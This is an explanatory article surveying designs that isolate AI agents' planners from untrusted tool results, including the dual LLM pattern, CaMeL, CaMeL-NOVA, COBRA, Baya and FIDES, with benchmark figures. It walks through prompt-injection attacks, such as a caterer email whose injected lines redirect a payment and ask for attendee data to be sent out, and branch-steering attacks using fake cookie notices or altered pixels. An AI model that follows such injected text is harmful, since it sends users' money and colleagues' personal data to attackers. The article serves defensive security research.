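# Recursive planning in AI agents and the isolation of untrusted results

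## Why an agent's own intermediate results are a security problem

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by choosing actions, such as searching a mailbox, opening a web page or making a payment, and software tools perform them. Most agents plan recursively, meaning the model uses the result of each action to choose the next. This lets an agent handle tasks that nobody could map out in advance, but it also lets anyone who can write text into a result, for instance by emailing the user, influence what the agent does next. Planting instructions this way is called prompt injection. Since 2023, researchers have proposed a family of designs that keep the planner, the model that chooses the agent's next action, away from text that outsiders could have written, but the planner often needs to know what that text contains.

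*Trident* (2026), a paper on one such design, gives a good example. A user tells an agent that Jane, the user's manager, has forwarded a caterer's email about last week's team offsite. The email contains an invoice and a few pending requests. The user wants the agent to handle the email's requests, pay from the team account and tell Jane when it has finished. But the email also contains two injected lines. One is a notice that the caterer's bank details have changed, with a new account number. The other is a request to send the attendee list, with everyone's dietary and access needs, to an outside address. Neither line looks out of place in a caterer's email, but an agent that follows them wires money to a stranger and leaks personal data about the user's colleagues.

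Real attackers write emails much like this one. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes examples from the security company Barracuda, including an invoice email with hidden instructions for an AI assistant to add a fake priority item to its summary, changing a vendor's payment details. That attack still needed an employee to read the summary and send the money, but an agent with access to the bank account could send it without the employee.

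### The agent loop

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe the standard design, the agent loop. It works like this:

1. The application sends the model the conversation so far, along with a description of the available tools. At the start, the conversation holds only the developer's instructions and the user's request.
2. The model generates text, which is either a final answer or a request to call a tool with particular arguments.
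3. If it is a tool request, the application runs the tool. The model cannot run anything itself.
4. The application appends the result to the conversation and returns to step 1.

The loop ends when the model produces a final answer. In the caterer case, the model asks to read Jane's email in the first pass. The whole email, including the injected lines, is then in the model's input for the second pass and every later one.

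The application labels each message as coming from the user or a tool, but it joins all the messages into one string before the model processes them, and the labels are just more text in that string. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), software developer Simon Willison calls this mixing of trusted and untrusted text the "original sin" of language models. Willison, who has written about the problem since 2022, knew of no reliable way to make a model obey instructions in one part of its input and ignore those in another.

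*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) puts the issue in terms of authority. The author of a web page has every right to decide what the page contains, and no right to decide what a visitor's agent does. Indirect prompt injection is what happens when text from such a source steers the agent anyway. (In the direct kind, a hostile user types the instruction.)

A model trained to ignore every instruction in a tool result would also ignore legitimate ones. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a website that tells the agent to enter a code sent to the user's inbox. An agent that ignored this instruction could not finish signing in. The problem is greater in the caterer case, where following the email's requests is the task.

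### What the attacker can and cannot touch

Papers on this problem mostly share a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker can do. Costa and colleagues trust the user, the model, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions. The attacker can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources, and can see the effects of some tool calls, such as an email arriving. *Trident* also assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works and can tailor the injected text to it.

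"Trusting" a model here means only assuming that nobody has tampered with it. A trusted model may still behave badly after reading hostile text, and the stronger designs offer guarantees that hold even if it does.

*ROPE* (2026) defines a successful attack in terms of state-changing tools, which alter something in the world or send data out. An attack succeeds if such a tool runs with a sensitive argument the attacker chose, or if it runs when the user never asked for the action.

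These assumptions exclude some real attacks. Hostile text that a user pastes into the chat carries the user's own authority. An injection that makes a summary misleading without causing a tool call usually falls outside the guarantees too. *SPA* (2026) points out that tool descriptions normally go into the planner's input before any tool has run, so hiding results doesn't stop a malicious description from biasing the plan.

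### The dual LLM pattern

The basic idea behind most isolated designs comes from a blog post, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed splitting the agent between two language models. The planner, which Willison calls the privileged LLM, takes the user's request and has access to the tools, but never reads untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools, so an injection that takes it over can corrupt its answers but cannot make it send or delete anything. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes messages between the two models.

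Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The planner instructs the controller to fetch the email and store it under a handle, `VAR1`, which is a name the planner can pass around without being able to read the content it stands for. The controller reports only that `VAR1` now exists. The planner then requests a summary of `VAR1`, and the controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `VAR2`. Finally, the planner instructs the controller to show `VAR2` to the user. The planner has read neither the email nor the summary.

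The scheme depends on never letting free text from the quarantined model reach the planner, because a summary of a malicious email can itself carry the malicious instruction. Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model sorts a text into one of a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the output is one of those categories and pass it to the planner.

Willison himself called the pattern "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text through defeats its purpose. He thought the alternative of asking users to approve every action was no better, because people soon learn to click "OK" without reading.

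### Control flow, data flow and integrity labels

The pattern also has a flaw, which Willison says the CaMeL paper from Google DeepMind found. For example, a user might ask the agent to "send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting", when the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. Without reading the notes, the planner can plan to find them, have the quarantined model extract the name and the address, fetch the document, and send it. An attacker who has edited the notes cannot add a step to this plan, but can get the quarantined model to return a different address. The agent then follows the original plan and sends the document to the wrong person.

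An agent's control flow is which actions run, in what order and under what conditions. Its data flow is which values end up in the arguments of those actions. Hiding the notes protected the control flow but not the data flow. In the caterer's email, the request for the attendee list attacks control flow because it adds an email the user never wanted. The changed bank details attack data flow because the user wanted to make a payment, but to a different account.

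A data-flow attack may not look like an attack. *SPA* notes that a false account number can do harm without any malicious instruction. Restricting the form of the quarantined model's answers doesn't help much, because the attacker's account number is also well formed. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), which tests agents that operate ordinary software, includes 78 tasks in which the attacker's value has the same type as the correct one and so passes any type check.

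To catch such substitutions, a system has to keep track of where each value came from. It can do so with integrity labels, which mark whether an outsider could have influenced a piece of data. The simplest scheme, as Costa and colleagues set it out, has two labels, $\mathbf{T}$ for trusted and $\mathbf{U}$ for untrusted, with the order

$$\mathbf{T} \sqsubseteq \mathbf{U}.$$

When the system computes something from several inputs, the output gets the join of their labels, written $\sqcup$, which is the higher of the two in this order:

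$$\mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{T} = \mathbf{T}, \qquad \mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{U} = \mathbf{U}, \qquad \mathbf{U} \sqcup \mathbf{U} = \mathbf{U}.$$

So one untrusted input makes the whole result untrusted. A set of labels with this kind of order and join is a simple example of a lattice. A rule outside the planner can then block any payment whose recipient carries the label $\mathbf{U}$. The label records where data came from, not whether it is true, so an honest caterer's account number copied from an honest invoice is still labeled $\mathbf{U}$.

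Once the planner itself reads an untrusted result, its whole input is labelled untrusted, or tainted, and so is every action it chooses afterwards. In an ordinary program, a condition affects only the lines inside its branch. An agent that decides afresh after every result has no point where the branch ends, so everything it does from then on stays tainted. *Trident* uses the established name for this problem, label creep. For example, if a strict rule forbids tainted payments, an agent that reads the caterer's email can no longer pay anyone, including the caterer.

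### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

If every task could go the way of the email summary, with the planner shuffling handles it never opens, there would be little left to solve apart from the data flow. Costa and colleagues give a precise account of which tasks can. They define a task $t$ as a user request, a list of tools and a set $D$ of possible starting states of the data, such as all the inboxes the user might turn out to have. In slightly simplified notation, let $S_t(d)$ be the set of all action sequences that solve the task when the data are $d$, counting tool calls and the final response but not the queries to the model. The task is data-independent if

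$$\bigcap_{d \in D} S_t(d) \neq \varnothing,$$

that is, if at least one sequence of actions works whatever the data turn out to be. If the intersection is empty, the task is data-dependent.

The task "Read the top three emails in my mailbox and send them to a colleague on Slack" is data-independent, because the same two calls complete it for any inbox, provided the second call refers to the emails by a handle. Sending a summary of the emails instead is also data-independent, since the quarantined model can write the summary and return it as another handle.

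Suppose the task is "read the top three emails, check whether any of them asks for a meeting, and if so create the calendar event". Every correct sequence creates an event if one of those emails asks for a meeting, and no correct sequence does otherwise. Because no sequence is correct in both cases, the task is data-dependent, and a planner that receives only handles has to guess.

Data dependence comes in degrees, which this definition does not capture. *Trident* grades requests by how much of the plan they leave to outside content. "Send an email to Jane telling her I'll be 15 minutes late" leaves none of it. The caterer request is in between, because it specifies whose email to follow, what the email is about and which account to pay from, but not what to do. "Do what Jane's email says" leaves the whole plan to the email. *Trident* argues that for requests like this, no policy can always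 distinguish what the user intended from what the attacker wants.

### The price of passing back everything, or nothing

In a data-dependent task, something derived from the untrusted data has to get back to the planner. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in the dual LLM pattern, where information must flow from the quarantined side to the privileged side, and calls securing that flow a central research problem.

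Passing back everything is the ordinary agent loop. *Trident* measured the damage on ReplanInject, its own set of 45 tasks in which the injection is in content the agent has to read. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and no defence, the attacks succeeded in 68.1% of attacked runs, and the share of runs that completed the user's task fell by 66 percentage points. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attacks succeeded in 12.9%.

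Neither is a current frontier model. The experiment excluded those because their developers train them to resist the kind of injections found in such benchmarks, so an undefended agent built on one of them would probably do better. But Sonnet 4.5 had resisted every attack in AgentDojo, an older, widely used benchmark where the injected goal usually has little to do with the user's task. Resistance to out-of-place instructions evidently does not fully carry over to instructions that look like part of the task.

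At the other extreme, the planner receives only handles. Costa and colleagues tested a design close to this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They compared an ordinary agent with one that hid every data field the benchmark's attacks can reach and had no way to inspect the hidden data. 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and none against the other. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed without attacks, and the last column shows that share for data-dependent tasks only.

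| Environment | Planner reads everything | Untrusted fields hidden | Data-dependent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 43.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 57.4% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

Hiding data reduced performance most in banking and Slack, where data-dependent tasks are common. Some of the loss arose because this agent also lacked a quarantined model and so could not summarise anything. However, the agent did better than it would have with all untrusted data hidden, because the planner could still read any field that the benchmark's attacks never target. CaMeL fixes its plan before reading any data. On ReplanInject, where nearly every plan depends on untrusted content, it completed 7.4% of tasks with GPT-4.1 even when there was no attack.

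For the meeting request, which has two cases, the planner can write a branch for each case in advance. Xiang and colleagues object that this doesn't work for tasks like fixing failed software tests, where each repair changes what the next failure looks like and nobody can list the possibilities beforehand. Even with prewritten branches, an attacker who controls the data can still influence which one the agent takes.

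Willison's exception for fixed categories had already allowed an option between these extremes. The quarantined model could return a yes or no to the planner, indicating whether the caterer's email contains an invoice. An attacker can make that answer false, but cannot use it to pass along a bank account number.

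## Plans fixed before any data is read: CaMeL and its version for computer use

A fact hidden from the planner can still affect what an agent does, as long as the planner has decided beforehand what should happen in each case. CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning), which Google DeepMind published in 2025, works this way. Its planner writes the whole plan as a program before the agent opens any email or file, and ordinary software then runs the program. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) calls this approach plan-then-execute, or code-then-execute when the plan is code. That paper expected most applications to lose little usefulness under the approach, provided the assistant could write a "sufficiently rich and flexible plan".

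### How CaMeL runs a request

Take again the request to send Bob the document he asked for in the last meeting. CaMeL's planner receives the request and a description of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python, a language that models already write well. Simplified, the program looks like this:

```
notes   = find_meeting_notes()
title   = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes, Text)
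address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes, EmailAddress)
doc     = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=doc)
```

The planner's work ends there, and an interpreter runs the program piece by piece and makes the tool calls. When it reaches `ask_quarantined`, it gives the notes to the quarantined model, requires an answer of the stated type, and stores that answer in a variable. The planner never receives the contents of the notes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that an injection in the notes cannot insert a tool call into such a program. It can at most corrupt an answer that later lines rely on.

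The restricted language leaves out features that make programs hard to analyse, such as arbitrary `while` loops and uncontrolled `break` statements (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A plan can process every email in a list, but it cannot retry an action indefinitely until it succeeds.

### What capabilities add

So far this is the dual LLM pattern with the plan written as code, and it has the same flaw. Someone who has edited the meeting notes can still change `address`. CaMeL deals with this by tagging every value in the program with capabilities, which record where the value came from (its sources) and who may see it (its readers). The interpreter tracks which values it computed from which others, so `address` inherits the untrusted source of `notes`.

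Before each tool call, CaMeL's interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. Willison describes an email policy that allows messages to known, trusted addresses without asking the user, and can ask about unknown ones. A policy can also block a confidential attachment if the recipient is not among its permitted readers, even when an injection supplied the address.

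CaMeL's policy for payments in AgentDojo is stricter. As Xiang and colleagues summarise it, the recipient must come only from the user and must be allowed to see all the payment details. In the caterer case, this policy would block payment to the attacker's account and to the caterer's own, since both account numbers come from the email.

Capabilities can express more than the labels $\mathbf{T}$ and $\mathbf{U}$, because a policy can depend on the specific recipient and document. According to *SPA*, however, their security depends on somebody writing a correct and complete policy for each tool, whereas a lattice applies one rule everywhere. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* also shows that tags that follow data but ignore branches are insufficient for some plans.

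Having the whole plan in advance also lets software check it before it runs. Suppose a company's security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL's policies look at one tool call at a time, so a plan without an approval step fails only when it reaches the disconnection, perhaps after a long and expensive investigation. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a finite-state machine, a map of every point the program can reach and every step between them, and check all the paths against rules about order. If a path breaks a rule, the planner gets a description of that path and repairs the plan. No tool has run yet, so the repair involves no untrusted data.

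### Planning for a screen the planner cannot see

CaMeL suits tools with names and defined inputs, such as `send_email`. It is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their basic actions are clicks and keystrokes, and the same click could open a preview or confirm a payment, depending on what is on the screen. These agents normally look at a new screenshot before every action, which an isolated planner cannot do.

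Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to this setting in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. In their system, CaMeL-NOVA, the planner still writes one complete program at the start, which they call single-shot planning. The program has to cover every state the screen might be in. The number of possible screens has no practical limit, but they argue that only a few situations are likely at any particular step, and that a good planner can list those. For example, a browser is either open or not, and a web page may or may not show a cookie notice.

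NOVA stands for "Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action", and the planner's instructions tell it to build each part of the plan in that order:

1. Observe. The program asks a quarantined model that can read images to describe the screen, or it fetches the text of the page.
2. Verify. The program calls `verify_hypothesis`, which gives a quarantined language model the description and a statement that the planner wrote in advance. The model compares the two and returns `OK`, `FAIL` or `UNKNOWN`.
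3. Act. The program clicks or types, then checks whether the screen changed.

One of the test tasks is "Browse the natural products database", which says nothing about what is on the screen at the start. Here is a much shortened version of how a plan might begin:

```
seen    = describe_screen("Is a browser open, and what does it show?")
on_site = verify_hypothesis(seen, "A website is open in the browser")

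if on_site == OK:
    box = find("the website's own search box")
    click(box)
    type("natural products")
else:
    open_browser_if_needed()
    search_web("natural products database")
```

The planner writes both branches before the agent reads the screen. At run time, the interpreter stores the quarantined model's description in `seen`, gets a verdict on it, and runs one of the branches. Nothing calls the planner again, so neither the description nor the verdict can reach it. An attacker who controls part of the screen can change what `on_site` and `box` contain, but cannot add a line to the program.

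Full plans are far longer than this. The paper's plan for this task distinguishes between a website, an empty browser page and the desktop, tries several descriptions of the accept-cookies button, and uses a second search method if the first finds nothing. Foerster and colleagues put such routines into the planner's standing instructions so that it didn't have to work them out for every task. They also had to advise the planner to explore the open website before leaving it. In this task, the planner tended to leave the open site, drugs.com, for a different natural products database that it knew from training.

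The table compares average plans for AgentDojo, where tools have names and typed inputs, with plans for screen tasks. The middle column shows CaMeL on the same screen tasks without the NOVA instructions or `verify_hypothesis`.

| Average per plan | CaMeL on AgentDojo | CaMeL on screen tasks | CaMeL-NOVA on screen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
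| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a quarantined model's answer | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

A CaMeL-NOVA plan has almost one branch per tool call, and roughly half of its steps are fallbacks that a given run never uses. The last row, which matters for security, shows that 79% of branch conditions in AgentDojo plans concern only the program's own bookkeeping, such as loop counters, compared with 9% in CaMeL-NOVA plans. Most of the other conditions in CaMeL-NOVA plans depend on what is on the screen or whether an earlier click worked.

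### How much performance survives

Foerster and colleagues tested the system on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice, most of which a script can grade. According to the abstract, CaMeL-NOVA retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models and improves smaller open models by up to 19%. Both figures depend on how many attempts the agent gets, because they use pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of $k$ independent attempts succeeds. The researchers call this an upper bound because it assumes that something can pick out the successful attempt. On a real computer, a failed attempt may also delete the wrong file before another attempt succeeds.

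The 57% figure is for Claude Sonnet 4.5. As an ordinary agent, it solved 109 of the gradable tasks in a single attempt. As the quarantined model inside CaMeL-NOVA, it solved 31 of those 109 (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts. The researchers limited the ordinary agent to 15 steps to reduce costs, and it scored 37.7% overall, compared with a published 58.1% with 50 steps.

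The 19% gain is relative. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model from ByteDance, scored 24.4% as an ordinary agent and 29.0% inside CaMeL-NOVA. But the first score is for one attempt and the second is for the best of three, and both include 30 tasks that OSWorld cannot grade and counts as solved. When those tasks are excluded and both agents get one attempt per task, the ordinary agent solved 60 of 339 tasks and CaMeL-NOVA solved 51. So on equal terms the small model did slightly worse inside CaMeL-NOVA too, even with a much stronger model doing its planning.

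Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) make a fairer comparison in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, giving every agent five attempts. They tested COBRA, a successor to CaMeL-NOVA with additional checks, on 361 tasks from a variant of OSWorld. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 solved 51.0% of them as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA. For Kimi K2.5, an open model, the scores were 42.1% and 25.5%. Planning without seeing the screen evidently still reduces the number of tasks solved, although by much less than one might expect.

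Performance depends mostly on the planner. Foerster and colleagues tried three models, including Claude, in the quarantined role on the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved alone. With five attempts, the models solved 39, 40 and 41 tasks. Changing the planner made far more difference. On a set of 17 tasks, GPT-5's plans succeeded on 12, while those of the weakest of the nine planners succeeded on 4. The weaker planners tended to leave out fallbacks, and some wrote nearly the same plan each time, so extra attempts rarely helped. The planning method also mattered. With three attempts, UI-TARS solved 35 of the 60 tasks with the NOVA instructions and 11 without them.

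The planner runs only once, which is a practical advantage. CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the undefended agent, a modest increase given that it has to write 200 lines of code before it starts.

### Branch steering

An attacker can exploit the plan itself. If the plan includes the step "when a cookie notice is visible, click its button", anyone who can draw a convincing cookie notice can make the agent click. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The attacker falsifies what the agent observes so that the agent follows a harmful path already in its plan. The attacker doesn't need to inject an instruction, and the planner has approved every action the agent takes.

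The threat model assumes a strong attacker who controls part of what the screen shows, such as an advertisement, and knows the user's task and roughly what the plan will look like. An attacker could plausibly know this much, because a website supports a limited number of tasks and planners tend to solve similar problems in similar ways. The shared routines for cookie notices and the like, which greatly improved performance, also make plans easier to predict.

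The researchers tested two kinds of attack. In the first, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice, and when the agent tries to dismiss it, it clicks through to a website the attacker chose. In the second, the attacker slightly alters the pixels of an advertisement so that the quarantined model picks the wrong link elsewhere on the page and gives a plausible reason for it. In the demonstration, the model chose a page about one drug over the natural products list, on the grounds that the drug was a natural product.

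They also tried two defences based on redundancy, which means getting the same information in a second way and comparing the results. One checks the quarantined model's answer against the underlying structure of the web page. The other combines this check with an independent model, typically from a different company, which examines the screenshot and the answer together. Against imitation cookie notices, the first check caught 6 of 10 attacks and the combination caught 5 of 10, but the combination faced a more sophisticated version of the attack, so the two results are not directly comparable. The first check also wrongly flagged 4 of 17 harmless tasks and the combination 3 of 17, usually because a genuine cookie notice looked fake. The pixel attack got past both defences, even at settings that put security well ahead of usefulness. The combination used 6.57 times as many tokens as the undefended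 agent.

An attacker can trigger only actions that are already in the plan, so the possible harm depends on what the plan contains. An attacker can send the agent to the wrong website with one false answer. Stealing money is much harder, because the user's task must already involve a payment, the agent must be logged in, and at least two false answers must agree, such as those about the recipient field and the confirmation button. Stealing data requires a plan that reads something and sends something.

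That protection helps less when the plan contains dangerous steps. Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench, a set of 101 tasks that includes bank transfers, warehouse orders and changes to drug doses. On the 74 attack configurations that suited ordinary computer-use agents, attacks succeeded 65 times against CaMeL-NOVA (87.8%) and 67 times against an agent with no isolation (90.5%). Some of these attacks leave the branch unchanged and only replace a value, such as one field in a form, which a fixed plan cannot prevent.

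CaMeL would usually handle this with a policy, but a call such as `click(412, 300)` gives a policy nothing to examine, and CaMeL-NOVA has no policies. COBRA instead checks the network request that the click causes the browser to send, which shows what the click does. Before reading any untrusted data, the planner writes the branching program and sets limits for each branch, such as which sites it may contact, which operations it may use there and which values certain fields may hold. A proxy, software between the agent and the network, then blocks any request outside the current branch's limits. With all of COBRA's protections on, none of the 199 attack cases in STEER-Bench succeeded, and the agent kept 97% of CaMeL-NOVA's performance on the same tasks without attacks.

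COBRA restricts what the agent can do if it takes a wrong branch but does not check whether the branch was right, so the limits have to be detailed and correct. In a sample of 30 cases, the planner's limits passed every check in 28. In one of the other two, they blocked a legitimate operation, and in the other they allowed an illegitimate operation. The level of detail depends on how much information COBRA has about a website. On WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections against web agents, COBRA without a description of the site's operations could only restrict which sites the agent contacted. It stopped the five attacks that led to other sites, but all 14 that misused the same site succeeded. With descriptions, it stopped all 19.

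Some values never appear in a network request. A checkout request may list the items but leave out the total, so the agent has to read the price from the screen, where a fake price may look just like the real one. Legitimate tasks can also fail when the correct value exists only in untrusted data. In one test, the user told the agent it could use the address in an existing record, but the agent stopped without finishing in all 11 runs where the record was genuine.

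### Replacing the screen with named operations

Another solution is to plan without seeing the screen. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Baya, a web agent whose plans use named operations such as "search products" instead of clicks. The planner searches a catalogue of these operations, writes a Python program and tests it against simulated responses, without access to the live website. If a step needs judgement, such as finding the reviews that complain about small ear cups, the program can call a model that returns data but cannot act.

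On 581 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark built on working copies of websites, Baya completed 77.8%. An ordinary agent with the same operations and a browser completed 66.7%, and one with only a browser 55.1%. On WASP, no attack made Baya carry out the attacker's instructions, while 16.2% and 25.5% of attacks succeeded against the ordinary agents. The isolated design was also more useful in these tests, but it took almost four times as long per task as the agent with the same operations (327 seconds against 87).

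However, the researchers had to build the catalogue by hand for each website, because the sites' own programming interfaces had gaps and sparse documentation. The discussion forum's interface offered 16 operations, enough for only a third of the forum's tasks, so the team wrote the missing ones. The security result also does not cover branch steering, because Chow and colleagues exclude what they call outcome manipulation, in which false data leads the program to a bad result by a permitted route.

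WebArena's tasks also favour plans fixed in advance. An earlier analysis, which Chow and colleagues cite, sorted the tasks by whether a program could be written in advance, and found none that required a new plan after reading untrusted content. A high score on WebArena is therefore little evidence of how a system would handle a task like the caterer's email. Chow and colleagues state that Baya cannot handle a request to find an email from the boss and "do whatever it says to do".

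### What a fixed plan cannot do

A fixed plan fails most obviously when the user's request leaves the decision to someone else's text. Xiang and colleagues give two examples in which a fixed plan fails even though the request is clear and nobody is attacking.

In the first, a user asks an agent to fetch last week's sales from a billing system and plot them. The planner writes a call to `/v1/invoices`, the address it knows. When the program runs, the server returns error 410, "Gone", because the company has replaced that interface with `/v2/invoices/search`. An ordinary agent would read the new documentation, change the address and adjust the code that processes the reply, but an agent with a fixed plan can only repeat the call, which will keep failing.

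The second example is a request to run a program's tests and fix the ones that fail. The basic steps are to run the tests, read the log, change the code and run the tests again, but the right change depends on what is in the log. One failure may come from a loop that stops one item too early, and another from two processes that interfere with each other, which could mean redesigning how they coordinate. Each fix also changes what fails next, so the agent may go through many rounds.

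A planner can prepare for some failures by writing more branches, as CaMeL-NOVA does. In the billing example, the plan could tell the agent to look up the current documentation if the call fails. Xiang and colleagues accept that this helps with a few foreseeable failures. But debugging has no short list of foreseeable failures, and a plan fixed before execution, as *Kaer* (2026) observes, has to account for every possible course of events. If each round of debugging can produce any of $m$ kinds of failure, a plan that spells out every possible history of $k$ rounds has $m^k$ endings. With ten kinds of failure and five rounds, that is 100,000 endings. A loop would shorten the program, but the planner would still have to know the ten kinds and the right response to each. CaMeL-NOVA already needs about 40 branches for tasks like finding a page on a website, where the possible situations are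 much easier to guess.

The plan could instead leave the difficult part to the quarantined model. The loop would then always read the log, write a fix, apply it and run the tests. But the fix is itself a program, so an outsider who can influence the log can also influence code that the agent is about to run, and the fixed outline around that code offers little protection. The billing example has a milder form of the same problem. If the quarantined model extracted the new address from the documentation, anyone able to edit the documentation could choose where the agent sends its requests.

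Besides influencing branches, an attacker who can cause an error can decide when the agent takes the fallback for it. STEER-Bench shows how effective this can be. More branches make a plan more capable but also give the attacker more ways to influence it, so adding them cannot solve both capability and security. Xiang and colleagues conclude that agents need a secure way to revise their plans while running.

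In practice, even these systems do some replanning. When a CaMeL program fails with an error, the planner can use a censored version of the error message to write another. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that this retry loop is outside the interpreter that checks policies, and that each new attempt starts with no taint even though it depends on errors from the last. Censoring the message reduces the risk but provides no formal guarantee.

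Baya allows up to three new plans after failures, and passes back only diagnostics generated by the trusted operations, never content from the website. This works well for small mistakes. If the planner leaves out a quantity because the documentation calls it optional, and the website rejects the request, a message that the quantity is required is enough to fix the program. It would not solve the billing example, because error messages can help the planner correct how it uses an operation in the catalogue, but can't add a replacement interface that the catalogue lacks.

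## Planning step by step with labelled and hidden results: FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft published FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) in 2025. Unlike CaMeL, which finishes its plan before any data arrives, FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, so its planner can change the plan after every result. Software around the planner labels every result, hides untrusted ones and checks each tool call against a policy before running it.

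### How labels travel through the loop

A FIDES label has two parts. The integrity part is $\mathbf{T}$ or $\mathbf{U}$, as before. The confidentiality part lists who may read the data. When the system combines two pieces of data, only people on both lists may read the result.

Tools attach the first labels. An email tool might mark the sender's address as trusted, because mail servers can authenticate it, and the body as untrusted. After that, FIDES applies two rules:

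- The model's output gets the join of the labels of everything in its input, because there is no precise way to tell which parts of the input affected the output.
- A tool's result gets the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may read.

For a tool $f$ whose call has label $\ell_f$ and whose arguments have labels $\ell_i$, the second rule is

$$\ell_{\text{result}} = \ell_f \sqcup \bigsqcup_i \ell_i \sqcup \bigsqcup_{x \in R(f)} \tau(x),$$

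where $R(f)$ is the stored data that $f$ may read and $\tau(x)$ is the label of item $x$. Anything the tool writes gets the same label. If the agent saves untrusted text in a file and opens the file later, the text is still untrusted.

FIDES then uses the labels to enforce policies. One policy allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. Another allows the agent to send data only to people who may read it. The second policy limits what a hijacked agent can leak, but it doesn't stop an injection from taking over the agent.

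### What the planner gets to see

In an ordinary agent loop, these rules block most work because one untrusted email taints the whole conversation. When Costa and colleagues added policy checks to an ordinary GPT-4o agent, its completion rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

FIDES therefore tries to keep the planner's label low. Let $\ell_\sigma$ be the label of the planner's conversation so far. When a result with label $\ell$ arrives, FIDES hides it behind a handle if

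$$\ell \not\sqsubseteq \ell_\sigma,$$

that is, if reading it would raise the planner's label. FIDES applies this test to each field separately, so the planner may see an email's date and sender but only a handle in place of the body.

When the planner uses a handle as an argument, FIDES replaces the handle with its content just before the tool runs, and the content keeps its own label. A policy can therefore allow a call in which the decision to send a message and the recipient are trusted but the message body is not.

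When passing handles isn't enough, the planner has two more tools:

- `inspect` puts the content behind a handle into the planner's conversation, which then takes on the content's label.
- `query_llm` sends hidden content to a quarantined model, along with a question and a schema, meaning a fixed form for the answer. Constrained decoding, which stops a model from generating anything that doesn't fit the schema, enforces the form. The answer comes back behind a new handle, so the planner still has to inspect it to learn what it is.

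### Three email tasks

Costa and colleagues illustrate the design with the three email requests described earlier. Under the simple policy they use, a tool call is safe if the model generated it from trusted inputs. The policy covers only what the planner has read, so an argument may be a handle for untrusted content.

| Request | Planner reads everything | Planner passes handles | Planner also has a quarantined model |
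|---|---|---|---|
| Send the emails to a colleague on Slack | Breaks the policy | Allowed | Allowed |
| Send a summary of the emails | Breaks the policy | Must inspect the emails, which breaks the policy | Allowed |
| Create an event if any email asks for a meeting | Breaks the policy | Must inspect the emails, which breaks the policy | Must inspect a yes-or-no answer, which strictly breaks the policy |

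The ordinary planner breaks the policy even when nobody is attacking, because it decides to send the message after reading three untrusted emails. A planner that passes handles calls the same two tools, but its second call is `send_message(to=colleague, message=#read_emails_0)`. The emails could not have affected this planner's decision to send the message, because it never read them.

For the summary, the planner uses `query_llm` and passes on the resulting handle. An injected line can still make the summary false or empty, and the colleague will receive it. A stricter policy that also required trusted arguments would block such a summary, but it would also block an accurate one.

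The meeting request is the data-dependent one. In simplified form, FIDES handles it like this:

```
read_emails(number=3)                                     -> #emails
query_llm("Does anyone ask for a meeting?", #emails, yes/no) -> #answer
inspect(#answer)                                          -> yes
query_llm("Extract the details", #emails, event)          -> #event
set_event(#event)
```

After the third line, the planner's conversation contains a value that came from untrusted emails, so the simple policy would forbid `set_event`. FIDES needs a looser policy that makes an exception for very small answers.

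FIDES has an advantage over a fixed plan when the planner can't write every branch in advance. For instance, the quarantined model could choose between "schedule a meeting", "send an out-of-office reply" and "forward the email". The planner would then work out the steps for that action, and could query the quarantined model again along the way.

### Label creep

If the planner inspects a whole email instead of a yes-or-no answer, its conversation label $\ell_\sigma$ becomes $\mathbf{U}$ (untrusted) and stays that way. FIDES then stops hiding other untrusted text and shows the planner the next untrusted email in full, because reading it no longer raises the label. The policy checks still apply, and they now block every consequential action that requires a trusted decision. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks fail this way because they ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

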